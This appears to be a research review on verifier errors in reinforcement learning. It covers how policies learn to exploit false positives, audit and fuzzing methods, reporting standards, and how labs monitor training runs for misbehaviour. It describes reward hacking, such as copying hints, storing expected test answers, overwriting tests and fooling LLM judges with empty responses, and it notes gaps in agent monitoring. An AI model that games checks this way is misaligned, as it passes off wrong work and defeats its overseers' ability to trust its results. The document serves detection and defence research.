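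But the hardened judges still accepted other empty responses between 8.75% and 31% of the time. By the calculation above, that could be enough for such a response to get more reward than a real attempt on hard problems, although the policies in this test didn't collapse. Another method trains the judge to reject responses that stop partway through. It reduced false positives on known empty responses to 0.1%, but its developers tested it only on fixed examples, without training a policy against the judge.

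Using several judges gives less protection against errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. One method that accounts for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Neither study used the combined verdict as a training reward.

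### What offline accuracy predicts

An offline test measures a judge on a fixed set of responses. During training, however, the policy learns to produce responses that the judge wrongly accepts, so mistakes that were too rare to affect the test results can become common.

The policy also learns to avoid a verifier's false negatives, which makes a poor verifier look better in training than it did offline. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points as a reward, even though xVerify-3B was 97.1% accurate on Chen and colleagues' test set and Math-Verify was 65.9% accurate. Part of the reason is that the policy trained with Math-Verify had learned to put its answers in a box, so it avoided many of the rejections that had lowered Math-Verify's offline score. The test set also included multiple-choice, classification and short-answer questions, which Math-Verify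 is poorly suited to. On math alone the gap was much smaller, as xVerify was 95.7% accurate and Math-Verify 86.7%.

Yan and colleagues' experiments support offline testing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with different verifiers and found that those with higher VerifyBench scores produced better policies. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges that scored 92% or more improved the policy, while those that scored 81% or less left it worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a best reward of 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 for one with 4 billion.

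However, the harm done by the weaker judges is hard to explain by their average error rates. Half of the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so accuracy is the average of 1 − FNR and 1 − FPR, which gives

J = 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge with 81% accuracy therefore has a J of 0.62, and even Llama-3.2-3B, at 61%, has a J of 0.22. If their errors were random, training with either should have improved the policy. J may have been lower on the training problems than on the benchmark, but random errors could explain the decline only if J were below zero. More likely, some errors followed a pattern and the policy learned to trigger them.

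Accuracy therefore seems useful for ruling out bad judges but much less useful for choosing among good ones. The two fine-tuned models in Huang and colleagues' hybrids had similar recall, 96.8% and 98.8%, but very different training results. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

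Gupta and Joshi provide more direct evidence from medical questions, where judges scored responses against written criteria. A weak judge's errors looked modest on a fixed set of responses, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. But more of the policy's gains came from those errors as training went on, and the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't really meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

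## Auditing the verifier before and during training

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that even a complete record of a training run's responses and verdicts is not enough to identify a verifier's false positives. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B, and only one kind is correct. Both kinds get a reward of 1 whichever is correct, so the rewards, the updates and all later responses are the same in either case. No analysis of the record can therefore show which kind is correct.

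### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues sort responses into correct, hacked and rejected. "Hacked" covers every wrong response that the verifier accepts, including ordinary mistakes. Let G, H and N be the probabilities that the policy produces each kind. The pass rate is p = G + H, and the hacked share, h = H/(G + H), is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong.

The hacked share of passing responses can grow while the policy improves. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80% and the hacked share from 10% to 30%, correct responses rise from 36% to 56% of all responses. If the pass rate then reaches 90% and the hacked share 50%, correct responses fall to 45%, although the training reward has risen throughout.

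To find out when the hacked share grows, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights must move to raise the log-probability of each kind of response fastest. Training on the average reward moves the weights in the direction

∇p = p(1 − p) · [(s_G − s_N) + h(s_H − s_G)]

The first part favors correct responses over rejected ones. The second favors hacked responses over correct ones, and it gets stronger as the hacked share grows. The ratio of hacked to correct responses rises when this direction agrees with s_H − s_G, which means when

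(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, the "leakage", is positive if learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones helps hacks more than it helps correct responses. For example, a coding model that learns to read the tests first might write more correct programs but gain even more from storing the expected answers. Leakage is negative if the habits that separate correct responses from rejected ones also separate them from hacks. The second term, the "hack bias", is never negative. Hacks earn rewards too, so the more of them the policy produces, the more the update favors them.

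In the simplest policy, which has one response of each kind and a separate score for each, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2h. The hacked share then grows only if hacks already outnumber correct responses. Real policies use the same weights for all their responses, so this threshold can differ. In a simulation with shared weights and an initial pass rate of two thirds, correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted responses were initially hacked, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the start when 50% were. In the 30% case, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or prevent it, so the initial number of false positives doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

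### What verdicts alone can't reveal

The argument about A and B leads to three limits. First, a monitor that uses only the training record can't reliably detect that hacks exist, because a run without any could leave the same record as a run with many. Its detection rate in the second run equals its false-alarm rate in the first. Second, even if hacks are known to exist, the monitor can't reliably identify them. For any accepted response, two accounts that fit the record give opposite labels, and the monitor will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Third, no adjustment to training based only on the record is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because suppressing A reduces hacks only if A is the hack, and reduces correct responses if A is correct.

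A KL penalty has this last problem. If the policy's divergence from the reference model is K, the probability of a hack can change by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. But the penalty also limits movement toward correct responses. Once K reaches 2, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer restricts the probability of a hack.

These results assume that nobody reads the responses with the task in mind, so any accepted response could be correct. A reviewer who sees a program overwrite its own tests has information that the verdict doesn't contain. The proofs still rule out a guarantee based only on reward curves, gradients or other figures calculated from verdicts.

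### Correcting the update with audited samples

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal the true label of some accepted responses. The audited hacks provide an estimate of ∇H, the direction that makes hacks more likely. If each accepted response has a 25% chance of an audit, each hack found counts four times, which makes the estimate right on average. The method removes the part of the estimate that lies along ∇p and moves the weights opposite to what remains, with strength λ. Because this correction is perpendicular to ∇p, it doesn't change how fast the pass rate is growing at that moment, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

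If the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction stays strong enough, the hacked share after time t is at most

h(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · h(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's rewards can push toward hacks, and κ measures how much of the correction remains after the projection. The initial share fades, and the part that can persist is at most D/(4λκ), which is 5% when D = 1 and λκ = 5.

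In the main experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected responses, the model went through 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 rollouts each. The table gives averages over five seeds on new problems. "Unprojected" means the method subtracted ∇H without first removing its component along ∇p.

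| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 labels per run. The projection, the more elaborate part of the method, made learning faster. With full auditing, accuracy at round 5 was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but the projection did not improve the final result. In the theory, the unprojected correction is the same as lowering the reward of every hack by λ, so simply overruling the verifier when an audit finds an error may work about as well.

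The task was also easy to audit, because it had one obvious hack and more than half of the accepted responses were wrong before GRPO began. Random audits would seldom find a rare hack before it spread.

The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but math checkers make this error more often than any other. With these false negatives, hacks can become rarer while total correctness falls, because the correct responses that the verifier rejects may disappear faster than the accepted ones increase. The three limits still hold in that case. The proofs also assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps, perfect audit labels, and a verifier and set of problems that never change. They leave out GRPO's normalization, clipping and the Adam optimizer. The growth condition describes only the current policy, and correctness can fall on some problems even when the average is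 guaranteed to rise.

### Auditing a policy's own responses

An audit can measure a verifier's errors without changing the training algorithm. It has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, using the prompts, sampling settings and length limit of the training run, and record the verdicts.
2. For each type of problem, choose accepted and rejected responses at random and get a trusted label for each from someone who doesn't know the verdict.
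3. Estimate the false-positive and false-negative rates for each type, allowing for how often the verifier accepts responses of that type.
4. Look for features that the errors share, fix the verifier or the problems, and repeat the audit on new responses as the policy changes.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did a small audit of this kind in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to false theorems. A language model had written a separate program for each theorem to check the answers. Reading those programs would have been slow and subjective, so one of the researchers judged 177 of the trained models' answers instead. The programs had accepted 101 of these answers, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid.

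The paper's "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In the sample, the false-positive rate is 2 out of 76 wrong answers, or 2.6%, and the false-negative rate is 2 out of 101 correct answers, or 2.0%. These two rates apply to training only if the sample has the same proportion of accepted and rejected answers as training does. If the programs misjudged the same shares of accepted and rejected answers but accepted only 100 of 1,000, about 98 of the accepted answers and 24 of the 900 rejected answers would be correct. The false-negative rate would then be about 20% and the false-positive rate about 0.2%.

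An audit of verdicts also can't show whether the reward encourages the right behavior. Zouak and colleagues trained one model with partial credit for each condition that a counterexample met and another with credit only for disproving the conclusion. In their main run, each model found counterexamples for half of the test problems. But when given true theorems in the same prompt format, the model trained with partial credit recognized only 34% of them as true, while the model trained without it recognized 65%.

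Trusted labels can also be unreliable when a strong language model supplies them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against reasoning judges also learned to get undeservedly high scores from the "gold" judge that was supposed to measure its real quality. Labels that feed back into training, as in the correction by Moya and colleagues, should therefore come from a different source than the labels used to measure the result.

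### How many responses to check

Auditors often find no false positives at all, and what this means depends on the number of wrong responses they checked. If the true false-positive rate is f, a verifier rejects all of n independent wrong responses with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the verifier accepts none of 300 wrong responses, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 wrong responses, again with none accepted. If the verifier accepts one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

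The 300 responses must all be wrong. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the auditors need about 1,500 responses to find that many wrong ones, and ten times as many to get a separate limit for each of ten problem types. Repeated attempts at the same problem provide less information than attempts at different problems. If errors within groups of eight attempts have a correlation of 0.53, the figure Xin reported for math checkers, then 304 responses from 38 groups provide only about as much information as 65 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4.5%.

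If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean that about half of the rewarded responses are wrong.

The limit also applies only to responses like those in the sample, and GRPO changes what the policy writes. A phrase that appears in one response out of 10,000 has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 300. If the phrase earns false passes, training can still make it common within 100 steps, as happened in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues and in the training of Meituan's prover. Auditing only before training and at the end would therefore not catch the problem in time. It seems worth adding an audit when reward rises suddenly, although the proofs show that the rise can't establish the cause.

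Between audits, developers can use other methods to watch for known kinds of cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model detected cheating by coding agents better when it could compare ten trajectories, with its F1 score rising from 0.45 to 0.63. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. On the subtler "semantic" hacks, the model's F1 score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

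Another study they cite found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracked hacking. The study then reduced the advantage of responses that showed the pattern strongly. The share of hacked responses fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while pass@1 on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

### Fuzzing the verifier

Random samples rarely contain unusual responses, so it makes sense to write some deliberately. This is a form of fuzzing, in which software developers feed a program many strange inputs and look for failures. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for math answers, code and tool calls (structured requests to another program, such as one to schedule an event). As in Xin's audit, the correctness of each altered response is known in advance. A loose verifier and a strict one then judge each response, and a person should review any that only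 the loose one accepts.

Ray put common bugs into the loose verifiers, such as taking the first number in a response as the answer. Over ten seeds, these verifiers accepted 83.2% of wrong math answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the missing checks one at a time. The table shows which check helped most, though the size of each drop in false acceptances depends on the order in which Ray added the checks.

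| Verifier | False-positive rate before | Most useful check | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math answers | 83.3% | Require a marked final answer | 60.0 |
| Tool calls | 87.4% | Check the argument values | 37.4 |
| Code | 55.0% | Check returned values, not printed text | 29.0 |

We can learn little from these rates about how often verifiers fail in practice, because Ray chose both the bugs and the responses that would expose them. The zeros for the strict verifiers show only that these verifiers handled the cases they were built for. An error that both verifiers share produces no disagreement, so this comparison can't find it.

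The tests on existing software are more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labeled wrong. All ten gave the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires the mark. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60 and, like Math-Verify, accepted all 40 correct responses, but it parsed only 76 of the 100 responses, while Math-Verify parsed 90. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, which gave it a false-positive rate of zero, but it had parsed none of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many responses a verifier could parse alongside its false-positive rate.

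Ray used a simple policy gradient to choose among fixed response templates instead of training a language model. When the loose math verifier supplied the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the chosen responses. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, it accepted 91%. Because the templates included many ready-made exploits, the experiment shows that rewards will select an exploit that is already available, but not how soon a real model would discover one.

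Fuzzing, static audits and some repairs need little computation compared with a training run. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's coding experiment would remove about half of the false positives the audit predicted. They also report that Rajan's automatic repair of nine faulty coding tasks cost $3.60. In another study, hardening the graders for tool-use tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

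### A protocol for reporting results

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a list of what every study should report. The table gives the main items, each with an example of the problem it addresses.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and settings, and separately those of the final grader | Two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of Xin's rewritten answers |
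| Both error rates, or J, with intervals, on the policy's responses at the start and end of training | A policy can make a rare false positive common |
| Results of attacks on language models used as verifiers | Some judges accept empty responses |
| A trusted reward next to the training reward, and the final checkpoint next to the best one | The best checkpoint can hide a later collapse |
| Pass@k as well as pass@1, and the variation between seeds | Two equivalent runs can differ by several points |
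| Results for several model families, with random and format-only rewards as controls | Coin-flip rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points |
| Audited answer keys, and the verdicts and code | Most of the BIRD examples that Zhu and Kang checked had errors |

The item about model families addresses a weakness in the research, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The protocol also warns against treating entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, as a sign of healthy training.

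Some training runs have no answer keys and use the policy's most common answer as the key. Studies of this method should measure the accuracy of both the keys and the rewards, because the two can differ widely. At the start of one run, only 37% of the keys were right but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong responses seldom matched a wrong key and so were still correctly marked wrong. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

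### What laboratories disclose

Some developers have begun to publish how they monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a long-term goal.

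An outside test found that OpenAI's own monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the test began on July 21 of that year. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week test by one employee of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two had access to OpenAI's code and monitoring prompts and interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their aims was to estimate how much of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents the monitoring covered. They did not assess changes that OpenAI was already making.

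By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system begins with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and, where necessary, people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current activity. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training among its main sources of evidence, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits.

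METR (2026) reported a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. It covered part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its model Opus 4.6.

Monitoring for misbehavior does not measure a verifier's error rates. It may catch an agent that tampers with its tests, but it misses errors that involve no misbehavior, such as when a checker rejects a correct decimal or a loose test suite passes a wrong program that was not written to exploit it. Meituan and Alibaba's Qwen team have published figures on errors in their rewards, but these include only the errors that their own new check or monitor could detect.
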